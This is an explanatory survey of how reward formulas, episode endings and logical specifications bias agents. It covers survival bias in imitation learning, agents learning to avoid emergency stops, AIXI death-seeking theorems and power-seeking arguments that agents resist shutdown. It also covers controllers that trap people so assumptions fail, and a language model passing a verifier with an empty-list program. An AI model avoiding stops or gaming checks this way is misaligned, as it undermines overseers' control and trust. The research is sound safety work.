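A reward formula with a built-in survival bonus can make an imitation learner look much better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. They used an untrained classifier that always output 0.5, so the formula −log(1 − D) gave the robot the same positive reward for every step. Without any demonstrations, the robot still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. It also outperformed behavioural cloning,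 which trains an agent to predict the expert's action in each state.

The positive formula, −log(1 − D), failed on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to quickly reach a chosen block or push one block next to another. An agent that used this formula, with the usual reward of zero after the episode ended, completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour from 600 human demonstrations.

A researcher can run the untrained classifier as a control in any imitation experiment. If it scores nearly as well as the trained one, the formula probably explains more of the result than the demonstrations do.

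### A learned reward for the state after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues proposed to stop assuming that the state after the end is worth zero, and to let the classifier learn its value as well. Their method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, works as follows:

1. Add an extra state to the end of every finished episode, both the expert's and the agent's. This is an absorbing state, meaning that it leads only to itself.
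2. Mark it with an extra input that is 1 there and 0 everywhere else, and set all its other inputs to 0.
3. Train the classifier on this state along with the ordinary ones.
4. Count the resulting reward for all the time after the end.

If the reward in the absorbing state is r, the rewards after the episode ends add γr/(1 − γ) to the return at the final move, or 99r when γ is 0.99. In the three-state example, suppose the classifier can't distinguish the expert from the agent in the absorbing state, so that D is 1/2 and r is 0.69. If the other rewards stay the same, the expert's route now returns 69.7, the route with one loop returns 69.0, and going back and forth forever still returns 35. The agent therefore gets the highest return by finishing promptly, even though every reward is still positive.

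In a task like Hopper, the expert rarely reaches an absorbing state by falling, so the classifier can learn that this state is typical of the agent and give it a low reward. The same method can therefore encourage an agent to finish one task and to stay upright in another. Using this method, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

Kostrikov and colleagues found that training was much less stable when they used the formula γr/(1 − γ) directly to calculate the value of the time after the end, so they had the algorithm learn that value step by step instead.

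### When only some endings count as success

Many tasks can end in several ways. A robot that has to pick up a glass can end the task by picking it up or by breaking it. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, point out that Discriminator-Actor-Critic handles such tasks poorly because it represents every ending by the same absorbing state. The large reward for the time after the end is therefore the same whether the glass is in the robot's hand or in pieces, and the agent can learn which ending to choose only from the smaller rewards before the end.

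They proposed the reward log D − log(1 − D), which they call neutral because it can be positive or negative. Suppose a perfect classifier gives +R for each of the expert's moves and −R for any other. If the agent follows the expert until the last move and then starts going back and forth, it alternates between −R and +R. The loss comes first and discounting shrinks each later reward, so the loop's total is negative. Completing the task earns +R, while ending the episode the wrong way on the last move earns −R. Looping and ending wrongly are therefore both worse than completing the task.

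If non-expert moves earned 0 instead of −R, as they roughly do with the positive formula, the loop would be worth more than finishing at any γ above about 0.62. Most training uses a γ much closer to 1.

Jena and colleagues tested the formulas on five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only opening the red one completes the task. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red door is still closed. In DistShift, the agent can end the episode by stepping into lava. The table shows how often each method completed the task.

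| Method | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

An agent trained with Discriminator-Actor-Critic opened the red door in GoToDoor about as often as an agent that picked one of the four doors at random. With the positive reward formula, the agents kept going until the time limit in every task.

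The advantage of the neutral reward over log D is less certain. Each figure comes from 60 runs, 20 from each of three trained agents, so the difference between 97% and 93% in GoToDoor is about two runs. Jena and colleagues also used their own version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic with a different learning algorithm, which may have affected its results.

The argument for neutral rewards also assumes that the classifier already recognises the expert's moves and that the agent can make them. Kostrikov and colleagues had found a problem with the same formula two years earlier. At the start of training, the classifier can easily tell the agent's moves from the expert's, so D is close to 0 and nearly every reward is negative. The agent can then learn to end the episode early before it has learned to imitate anything. The neutral formula is safest once the agent is fairly good, and a learned reward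 for the absorbing state can help before then.

### Two small tests for both biases

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned the three-state example into two quick tests for imitation learning software. The agent can move back and forth between two states until a limit of 10 steps, or leave for a third state and end the episode early. In EarlyTerm+, every state gives a reward of +1, so the agent should stay as long as possible. In EarlyTerm−, every state gives −1, so it should leave as soon as it can. The agent doesn't see these rewards and has to learn from an expert that acts correctly.

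A learner biased towards staying in the episode does well on EarlyTerm+ and badly on EarlyTerm−, and one biased towards ending it early does the reverse, so a good score on one test means little without the score on the other.

Freire and colleagues ran three publicly available implementations of GAIL, each with 15 random starting points. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random moves on EarlyTerm−. The third failed on EarlyTerm+ but succeeded on EarlyTerm−. A researcher who compared them only on walking robots could easily mistake the first two implementations' tendency to stay in the episode for better imitation.

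The tests also exposed a flaw in a program that learns from comparisons between pairs of short recordings. It always compared recordings of equal length and ignored whether they led to the episode ending early. Since every state in a test gives the same reward, the program learned nothing from the comparisons. It kept its random initial reward, so it performed perfectly in some runs and no better than chance in others.

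The tests have only one early exit, so they can't detect the weakness that Jena and colleagues found in Discriminator-Actor-Critic. A designer whose task can end in success or failure also needs a test with at least one exit of each kind.

### Stopping an episode without treating it as the end

Some episodes stop for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent's performance, such as a time limit. A robot that is walking well when the time runs out would have gone on walking, and the learning algorithm should take that into account. Many algorithms keep an estimate V(s) of the return the agent can expect from state s onwards. After each step with reward r and next state s′, they move the estimate for the previous state and action towards a target:

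- termination: r
- truncation: r + γV(s′)

Termination treats everything after the stop as worth zero, while truncation stops the episode but still counts the estimated value of what would have followed. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* makes a similar distinction in the reward for one of its balancing tasks, where a pendulum receives −10 on the last step if it fails but not if it reaches the time limit.

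*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter when a supervisor uses an emergency stop. The agent receives −1 when the supervisor stops it and 0 otherwise. It starts from an existing policy, such as one learned from demonstrations, and is also rewarded for staying close to that policy. The targets below assume γ = 0.99 and two invented values for the state after the stop.

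| What happens | V(s′) = 10 | V(s′) = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 9.9 | −9.9 |
| Stop, treated as termination | −1 | −1 |
| Stop, treated as truncation | 8.9 | −10.9 |

With truncation, a stop loses the agent exactly 1 point in both columns, as the designer intended. With termination, a stop loses the agent 10.9 points when the future looks good and gains it 8.9 points when the future looks bad, so the designer no longer controls whether the agent avoids being stopped, or how strongly.

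Pronovost and colleagues tested termination on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must touch down on a landing pad. They set the penalty for a stop to zero, so the agent had no stated reason to change its initial policy. It still learned to avoid stops, because a stop cut off all later reward, and its landing success rate collapsed. They concluded that termination alone was enough to make the agent put avoiding stops above everything else, so their own method uses truncation.

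Truncation isn't right for every ending. If a fall would break the robot, the time afterwards is worth little, and termination with positive rewards represents that correctly. Truncation also relies on an estimate of the value of the state after the stop. If every episode stops there, the agent never sees what would have come next, so the estimate may be badly wrong.

Changing how the algorithm treats a stop also doesn't give the agent an incentive to do the task. Pronovost and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that learns only to avoid stops. In one version of Lunar Lander, the simulated supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The earlier method avoided stops by staying away from the ground, so it met its objective without ever landing. The Road Runner agent whose fatal moves a person blocked was still rewarded for its game score, but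 this one was rewarded only for avoiding stops.

Pronovost and colleagues attribute the result to how much information a stop gives about the task. Only the expert's policy would avoid all stops if the supervisor stopped every move that differed from the expert's, but many useless policies also avoid them when the supervisor stops only a few dangerous moves. Rewarding the agent for staying close to a policy that already encoded some knowledge of landing gave it a way to choose among the policies that avoid stops. In a test where the simulated supervisor reacted 32 steps late, this agent landed successfully 99% of the time, compared with 1% for the method that learned only from stops.

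## The AIXI result that negative rewards make an ideal agent seek death

The corridor agent and the pendulum agent gained by ending their episodes because everything after the end counted as zero reward. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proved that an idealised agent can behave the same way even when nobody has assigned a value to its death.

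### How AIXI learns and chooses

The agent belongs to a family based on AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI can learn any environment that a computer program could generate. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward.

AIXI treats every program that might be producing its percepts as a hypothesis. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. A 10-bit hypothesis therefore starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit hypothesis with about one in a million. After each percept, AIXI shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it best. It then takes the action with the highest expected return, averaged over all the hypotheses by weight.

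Nobody can build AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no finite computation can approximate it, although a computation can approach a version whose return is within a small margin of the best. Researchers use AIXI to study what follows from maximising reward when learning and planning are as good as possible.

AIXI is also not part of its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare the agent to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but is not inside the game. Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy, so it is not obvious how the agent could die.

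### Missing probability as death

Some programs print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. No general procedure can identify all of these programs, so AIXI has to keep them among its hypotheses. As a result, the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call a probability function with such a shortfall a semimeasure, and the shortfall is the semimeasure loss:

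L = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts)

Suppose an agent expects to see a light with probability 0.6 and darkness with probability 0.3, and no other percept is possible. The remaining 0.1 is the loss, the probability that no further percept arrives.

Martin and colleagues interpret this loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. A policy in this framework takes a history that ends in a percept and returns an action. If the next percept never comes, the policy gets no new input, and the agent never acts again.

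They then show that this kind of death is worth exactly as much as an endless state with a reward of 0. The proof starts with any environment that has some semimeasure loss and builds a second one from it:

1. Add a new percept that stands for death and carries a reward of 0.
2. Give it exactly the probability that was missing from the original environment.
3. Once it has appeared, make it appear at every later step, whatever the agent does.

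The probabilities in the second environment add up to 1. Every ordinary percept keeps its old probability and reward, so it contributes the same amount to the return. The death percept adds 0. Every policy therefore has the same value in both environments, and an agent that maximises value will behave the same way in each.

Sutton and Barto's textbook sets the reward after the end of an episode to zero by convention. In the AIXI result, the zero arises because no terms are left to sum after death. The agent therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, although its design doesn't specify that number.

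### Certain death under positive and negative rewards

The next two theorems concern AIμ, a version of the agent that knows its true environment from the start. In both, rewards are bounded and the agent has at least one action that is certain to kill it immediately. By the argument above, that action has a value of 0.

If no reward is negative, as with rewards between 0 and 1, AIμ avoids the fatal action. The proof assumes that at least one available action has a value other than 0, since otherwise the agent has nothing to decide. With no negative rewards, that value must be positive, so the action is better than dying, which has a value of 0.

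If every reward is negative, AIμ takes a fatal action. Any action that might leave it alive leads to at least one possible negative reward and no positive ones, so its value is below 0. Death has value 0, so it is the best option. The agent avoids further negative rewards by ensuring that it receives no more rewards, which satisfies its objective vacuously.

Martin and colleagues summarise the two cases as rewards in the ranges [0, 1] and [−1, 0], but the proof for the second case needs rewards strictly below 0. If a reward of exactly 0 is possible, the agent may be able to stay alive and receive 0 forever, which is worth as much as dying.

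Both theorems are about certain death. If an action only risks death, an agent may take it or avoid it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent has two actions. The safe one earns 1 point. The risky one earns 2 points but has a 50% chance of ending the run before the points arrive. Rewards on successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The table also covers the case where the designer subtracts 3 from both rewards.

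| What the agent always does | Rewards of 1 and 2 | Rewards of −2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the safe action | 1 | −2 |
| Takes the risky action | 2/3 | −1/3 |

The agent avoids the risk with the original rewards but takes it after the subtraction. As in the corridor, subtracting a constant changes the agent's behavior because its choice affects how long the run lasts.

An agent with positive rewards isn't always cautious, either. If the risky action earned 4 points instead of 2, taking it every time would return 4/3, and the agent would accept a 50% chance of death at every step.

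### Why survival makes the world look safer

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate its chance of dying from experience. Martin and colleagues proved that this estimate is biased, because the agent can observe its survival but never its death.

Suppose an agent is weighing two hypotheses that predict the same percepts in the same proportions. Under the risky one, each step carries a 10% chance of death, so the percept probabilities add to 0.9. The safe one scales them up to add to 1, so death never occurs. The risky hypothesis therefore gives each percept 0.9 times the probability that the safe one does, and the odds of risky against safe are multiplied by 0.9 with every step the agent survives. After 20 steps, they are 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of their starting value.

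If the agent initially considered both hypotheses equally likely, its belief in the risky one falls from 50% to about 11%, and its estimate of the chance of dying on the next step falls from 5% to about 1.1%. If the environment is risky, the true chance is still 10%.

Of 1,000 agents in the risky environment, about 122 would survive the 20 steps, and all of them would have become more confident that they were safe. The other 878 would have died, so they could not learn from the evidence that they were in danger. In general, an agent's odds for the risky hypothesis over its safe counterpart never rise, and they fall whenever it survives a step that could have killed it.

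Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the path it follows, even if the true risk does not. They assume that the true environment is computable and that AIXI's hypotheses include both this environment and its safe counterpart. The result may matter little in practice if the danger is constant, because with a 10% risk of death per step, only about one agent in 38,000 survives 100 steps.

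### What this means for an agent that seeks death

The learning result holds whether rewards are positive or negative, but its effect on behaviour depends on their sign. An agent with positive rewards that survives a series of risks will come to underestimate them and may take more. An agent with negative rewards that repeatedly tries and fails to die will come to doubt that its method works.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for each step it waits, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Waiting forever returns −10. The agent can also jump from a ledge. If the jump kills it, the return is 0. If it survives, the reward for that step is −1.5, and waiting forever afterward brings the return to −10.5. Jumping has the higher expected return when the agent puts the chance of death above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

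Now suppose the agent starts out 90% sure that each jump has a 10% chance of killing it, and otherwise thinks jumping is harmless. It first estimates the risk at 9%, so it jumps. Each jump it survives lowers the estimate, which falls to about 4.7% after 22 jumps. The agent then stops jumping and waits, even if the true risk is 10% and jumping is still its best option. In that case, only about one agent in ten would live long enough to make this mistake.

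The agent can more easily rule out a method of dying that it believes always works. Surviving once refutes that belief, and the agent can move on to the next method.

An agent may never revise its beliefs about actions it hasn't tried. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent beside a cliff, where staying put is always safe and jumping always kills. An agent with positive rewards never jumps. While it stays put, the hypotheses that the cliff is deadly and that it is harmless predict the same percepts, so their relative weights never change. The agent becomes sure that it will survive if it keeps acting as it does now, but it may still believe that a jump would kill it. An agent with negative rewards has a reason to jump, and it either dies or learns that the cliff is harmless.

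### Missing probability as ignorance

The death theorems depend on interpreting semimeasure loss as death, which is open to dispute. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argued that an agent that models its environment from outside cannot properly represent the destruction of its own hardware, and might drop an anvil on its own head. In a later comment on the essay, Cole Wyeth pointed out that AIXI does consider histories that end, because some of its programs loop forever without further output. AIXI therefore has hypotheses in which its percepts stop, but these may not match what would happen if someone broke the machine.

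In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter propose a different interpretation of semimeasure loss, although Hutter also co-wrote the death theorems. They know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match a chance of death. A hypothesis that stops making predictions may just leave what comes next unspecified. The missing probability then represents ignorance, and many complete probability distributions are consistent with what the hypothesis does predict.

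The agent needs a rule for choosing actions given these distributions. Wyeth and Hutter study a pessimistic rule, the Choquet integral, which values each policy by the worst distribution in the set. In effect, it gives all the missing probability to the continuation with the lowest possible rewards.

If the rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is 0 forever. The pessimistic value then equals the ordinary one, as Wyeth and Hutter prove, and the agent still avoids a certain loss of all future percepts. But if the rewards lie between −1 and 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever. An action certain to cause this loss then has the lowest possible value instead of the highest. The death-seeking result no longer holds, and the agent avoids the loss unless every alternative is just as bad. Wyeth and Hutter do not draw this conclusion about death-seeking, but it follows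 directly from their rule.

In the example with the safe and risky actions, the lowest reward is 1, so the pessimistic rule assigns a reward of 1 to every step after a loss. The risky policy then returns 4/3 instead of 2/3 and is better than the safe one. If the designer subtracts 3 from every reward, the risky policy returns −5/3 and the safe one −2. The ranking no longer depends on the constant, because the rewards assigned after a loss shift by the same amount as the others.

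The ignorance reading also has a technical advantage. With a suitable utility function, a computation can approach the pessimistic value steadily from below, which isn't generally possible for the ordinary value when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst. An agent could instead rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. This removes the loss, so the agent would have no reason to seek or avoid it. Rescaling fails only when the loss is total, because no probability remains to scale.

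A designer who accepts the death interpretation doesn't have to give death a reward of zero. Martin and colleagues note that the designer could add an explicit death state with any chosen reward. If ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 0 and the death state gives −1 forever, the agent no longer gains by dying. Kostrikov and colleagues' work on imitation likewise drops the assumption that the time after the end is worth zero.

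### Why most reward functions favour staying on

A well-known set of theorems seems to conflict with the AIXI result. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid being shut down. They study environments with a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and treat shutdown as a terminal state.

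"Most" here refers to a count over every possible way of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states. For any reward function, the best state to end up in is a state other than shutdown in at least as many of these arrangements as it is the shutdown state.

Suppose an agent can stay forever in one of three states: off, in the kitchen or in the garden. The rewards 0, −1 and −2 can be assigned to these states in six ways, with one reward for each state. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, and the kitchen or the garden has it in the other four, so the agent stays on in most cases. Adding 10 to all three rewards doesn't change the agent's choice, because the reward for being off rises as well.

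The shutdown state is at a disadvantage only because it is one state among several. In the video game Pac-Man, which Turner and colleagues use as an example, moving into a nearby ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while moving in other directions leaves thousands of outcomes open. Under most ways of assigning rewards to these outcomes, the player can reach the best one only by staying alive.

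Martin and colleagues consider a different situation, in which death always has a value of 0 and the rewards for living are either all negative or all positive. If being off is worth 0 and the kitchen and garden are worth −1 and −2, the agent prefers to be off, even if the two rooms' rewards are swapped. If the rooms are worth 1 and 2, it never prefers to be off. Turner and colleagues count the arrangements that favour shutdown, but also those in which one of the rooms is worth 0 and being off is worth −1 or −2. The death-seeking theorem excludes these, so both results can be true of the same environment.

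Later work extends the counting argument to agents that do not choose perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers any decision rule that can be redirected from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one by changing its settings, such as its reward function. The result does not cover a rule that picks the same action whatever its settings. Turner concludes in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, because most possible goals conflict with human ones.

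The count alone does not establish that conclusion. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent maximises its actual rewards, not rearrangements of them. He gives a reward function that favours shutdown and two rearrangements that do not, and argues that we can learn little from the rearrangements about how the original agent will behave. Turner and colleagues themselves note that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some arrangements are more likely than others.

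Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we divide the world into states. His example replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. A sensible agent might value all these states alike. In that case, counting them separately is a poor guide to its behaviour, and the same doubt applies to the original count of states outside shutdown.

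A designer can often predict whether a particular agent will prefer shutdown more accurately than either general result allows, by comparing the value the agent assigns to being off with the best return it expects from staying on. If all its rewards are negative and the time after shutdown counts as zero, the agent will prefer to be off, no matter how many other reward functions would have kept it running.

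## Controllers and programs that satisfy a logical specification by making its condition false

A system either meets a logical specification or doesn't, whereas a reward function gives it a score. If the specification has the form "if A, then B", the system meets it whenever A is false. For example, engineers designing a chip that shares one memory among several processors might require that "every request is eventually granted". A chip with a broken request wire meets this requirement, because no request ever arrives.

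### The logic of requests and grants

Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, which describes how a system behaves over time. A run is one possible history of the system, an endless sequence of steps. Two operators are enough for the examples here:

- G p means that p holds at every step from now on.
- F p means that p holds now or at some later step.

The requirement on the chip is then:

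G(request → F grant)

At a step without a request, the part in brackets is true whatever the chip does. Together, the two operators in G F p mean that p happens again and again forever, since at every step another p is still to come.

A model checker is a program that tests a formula like this against a model of the design. If some run breaks the formula, the checker returns that run as a counterexample. Otherwise it reports only a pass, so the engineer can't tell from the result whether the chip works or has a broken wire.

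### How vacuity detection works

In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM described a way to detect vacuous passes, mainly those in which a formula's condition never came true. In their experience, about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, a figure quoted in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010). Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi generalised the method in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003) to test whether every part of the formula affects the result.

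For a formula that has passed, the check works as follows:

1. Pick one part of the formula.
2. Replace it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy.
3. Run the model checker again.
4. If the stricter formula also passes, the chosen part made no difference, and the original pass was vacuous.

Replacing "F grant" with "false" in the chip's requirement gives G(request → false), which means no request ever arrives. Replacing "request" with "true" gives G F grant, which means grants keep coming whether or not requests arrive. The table applies both replacements to three invented designs.

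| Formula | Broken request wire | Grants only on request | Grants every third step on a timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(request → F grant) | pass | pass | pass |
| No request ever arrives | pass | fail | fail |
| Grants keep coming | fail | fail | pass |

Only the middle design fails both stricter formulas, so only its original pass is non-vacuous. The counterexample to "no request ever arrives" is a run in which a request arrives, and a grant must follow because the design satisfies the original formula. Such a run is an interesting witness, meaning one that satisfies the formula non-vacuously. The engineer can read through it to see how the chip grants a request.

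A vacuous pass isn't always a fault. The timer design's grants don't depend on requests, but a fixed rota may be a sensible way to share a memory. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't consider every vacuity a problem. They also note that some definitions of vacuity need algorithms that take a lot of computation to check, so an engineer may wait a long time for a warning that doesn't matter.

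*Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that vacuity checks have become a standard step in commercial model checkers, but that no equivalent exists for the commands and test suites usually used to judge whether an AI agent has finished its work.

### Controllers that stop their own assumptions from holding

A model checker examines a design that already exists. In reactive synthesis, a program builds the controller itself from a specification of the form:

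assumptions about the environment → guarantees about the system

The environment is everything the controller doesn't control, including people. The specification includes assumptions about it because many tasks are impossible in a hostile enough environment. But a controller can often influence its environment, and then it can satisfy the specification by making an assumption fail. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the team's players gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring one of them.

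Imagine a robot that carries parcels from a hall to a storeroom. Boxes keep piling up in the doorway between the two, and a person comes out of a side office to clear them. The designer writes:

G F (doorway clear) → G F (parcel delivered)

| What happens | Doorway keeps being cleared | Parcels keep arriving | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person clears the boxes and the robot delivers | yes | yes | met |
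| The person clears the boxes and the robot stands idle | yes | no | broken |
| The person chooses to stay in the office | no | no | met |
| The robot parks against the office door | no | no | met |

The designer included the assumption to cover the case in the third row, since no robot can deliver through a blocked doorway. But the robot also satisfies the formula without delivering in the fourth row, where the person would have come out and cleared the boxes if the robot had let them.

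Synthesis programs regularly produce this kind of controller. In *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015) used a standard synthesis program to generate a controller for a robot that patrols between two places while avoiding a moving obstacle, which could be a person. They assumed that the obstacle would eventually move away after being next to the robot for a long time. When the obstacle stood in a corner, the robot often went to block the obstacle in, and headed for its own goal only if it was already very close to that goal.

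Ehlers and colleagues trace this to the algorithm's search, which works backwards from positions in which the controller has already won. A position in which the environment has no legal move counts as one of these, so the algorithm may find a route to such a dead end before it finds a route to the goal. It also does not distinguish between waiting for a door that may open and waiting for a door that the robot is keeping shut.

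### Repairing the assumptions

One remedy is to reject assumptions that the controller can make fail. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, require that some implementation of the environment can satisfy the assumption. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) includes a similar condition in its definition of an assumption. The parcel specification fails this test because the person cannot keep clearing the doorway if the robot parks against the office.

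For formulas in full linear temporal logic, the test is as hard as synthesis itself. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* gives the test's complexity as 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length. Much practical work therefore uses a fragment of the logic, GR(1) (generalised reactivity of rank 1), which has far faster algorithms. It allows conditions that must hold at every step or must keep recurring.

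Spectra Tools, a set of programs for writing and checking specifications, can test whether a GR(1) specification is well-separated, meaning that the controller can't force the environment to break an assumption from any state it can reach. The user guide gives the example of a robot that has to find stations. The specification assumes that the robot will always find another station eventually, and that its position relative to a station doesn't change while its motor is off. The controller can therefore make the first assumption fail by switching the motor off between stations. The tool identifies these two assumptions, out of five, as the cause.

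Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, ran such a test on 79 specifications and found that the problem was common.

Once the designer knows which assumption is at fault, a small change may be enough. The parcel specification could assume instead:

G F (doorway clear, or robot parked against the office door)

A robot that parks there forever now makes the assumption true, so it must also deliver parcels, which it can't do while parked. A robot that keeps out of the way is still excused from delivering parcels if the person chooses not to come out. But the designer would need another exception if the robot could also trap the person in the storeroom. Ehlers and colleagues object to this approach in general because the exceptions can be numerous and hard to find, and synthesis was supposed to save designers from finding such cases by hand.

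### Restricting the controller

The alternative is to leave the specification unchanged and restrict the controller. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, require the controller to be non-conflicting, which means that at every point in every run, the environment must still be able to fulfil its recurring assumptions. The robot may stand in front of the office for a while, but its plan may not leave the person permanently unable to get out. Ehlers and colleagues had proposed a very similar condition under the name "cooperative controllers". Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, also build controllers that never prevent an assumption from holding, even where the specification allows it.

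A designer can't get the same effect by adding the usual kind of formula to the specification, because such a formula describes a single run, which includes only what happened. Whether the environment could have done something else depends on the other runs the controller allows, so the synthesis algorithm has to check this separately.

Majumdar and colleagues measured the computational overhead on mazes three cells wide. A robot had to keep visiting certain cells in the outer columns, assuming that another robot would keep visiting certain others, and both had to pass through the middle column. In the smallest maze, the standard controller could drive its robot into one of the other robot's target cells and leave it there, blocking the other robot. They also built a version in which blocking was impossible because the other robot could move two steps at a time and jump over the first. The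 table gives the number of states in each controller and the time needed to compute it.

| Height of maze | Standard method | Non-conflicting method | Standard method, blocking impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cells | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s | 35 states, under 1 s |
| 10 cells | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s | 1,119 states, 1 s |
| 20 cells | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s | 3,926 states, 37 s |

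In every maze where the controller could block the other robot, the standard method produced one that did. In the largest of these mazes, the non-conflicting method took about ten times as long and produced a controller about 90 times as large. Most of the difference in size comes from doing the task instead of blocking. When blocking was no longer possible, the standard method's controller grew from 64 states to 3,926.

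Ehlers and colleagues found a similar overhead in a maze of 32 by 32 cells. The standard method needed about 28 seconds and 205 megabytes of memory, and the cooperative one needed about 464 seconds and 590 megabytes. In theory, the worst-case time for these cooperative methods grows at the same rate as for standard GR(1) synthesis.

A non-conflicting controller only has to leave the environment one way to fulfil the assumptions made about it, and a real environment may be unable to use that way. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a second robot that must return to the lower left of the maze to recharge before it can go to the upper right. If the controller leaves only the direct route open, the second robot is stuck, even though the controller has met the condition. In the parcel example, leaving the office door free for one second at a time might formally meet the condition but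 be too brief to use in practice.

### Other ways to treat assumptions

Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches against four goals, and none met all four. The goals are that a controller should keep its guarantees when the assumptions about its environment hold, keep them as well as possible when those assumptions fail, keep trying when success depends on luck, and help the environment fulfil the assumptions.

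One idea is to score outcomes instead of treating them as true or false. Suppose a controller gets 2 points if it keeps its guarantee, 1 if both the assumption and the guarantee fail, and 0 if only the guarantee fails. Parking against the office door then scores 1. Waiting to one side, and delivering when possible, scores 2 if the person comes out and 1 if the person doesn't. Waiting seems better, but synthesis algorithms usually compare worst cases, and in the worst case both plans score 1. The algorithm won't rank waiting higher unless it also compares the plans' scores when the person comes out.

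Standard GR(1) synthesis already contains a partial fix, which forbids the controller to break an every-step guarantee before the environment has broken an every-step assumption. Bloem and colleagues give an example in which the environment must keep sending requests, but may not send another until it has received a grant. A controller that never grants anything therefore stops the requests and makes the assumption that they continue fail. If each grant is due one step after the request, the fix rules out this controller, because it misses a deadline first. If the grant is only due eventually, there is no step at which it is late, so the controller is allowed.

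Assume-guarantee synthesis, which Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger introduced in 2007, builds a controller for each side. Together, the two must fulfil both specifications, so a plan that traps the person no longer counts as a solution. Each controller must also work with any replacement for the other that fulfils the other's specification. This second requirement can rule out every solution. In one of Bloem and colleagues' examples, a process has to repeat its partner's signals one step later and must itself signal at least every second step. It works with a partner that signals every second step, but not with a slower one, which is also allowed. The method therefore finds no solution, even though the two processes could work together.

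### Specifications written by language models

Specifications for programs with a proof of correctness have the same "if A, then B" form. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, each function has a contract. Its precondition describes which inputs the function accepts, and its postcondition describes what the function guarantees about the output. The verifier proves that every accepted input produces an output that meets the postcondition. As in *SpecRL*, the contract is trivially satisfied if no input can meet the precondition or if every output meets the postcondition.

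A specification that looks demanding can have a trivial solution. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether language models can write formally verified programs, includes a task to sort a list and remove its duplicates. The specification required the result to be in order, and required a number to be in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. A model wrote a program that returns the empty list for every input, and the proof checker accepted it. No number is in the empty list or occurs there once, so both sides of the second condition are false for every number, and the condition holds. Splitting that condition in two would fix this, with one part requiring the result to contain the same numbers as the input and the other requiring each number in the result to occur there once.

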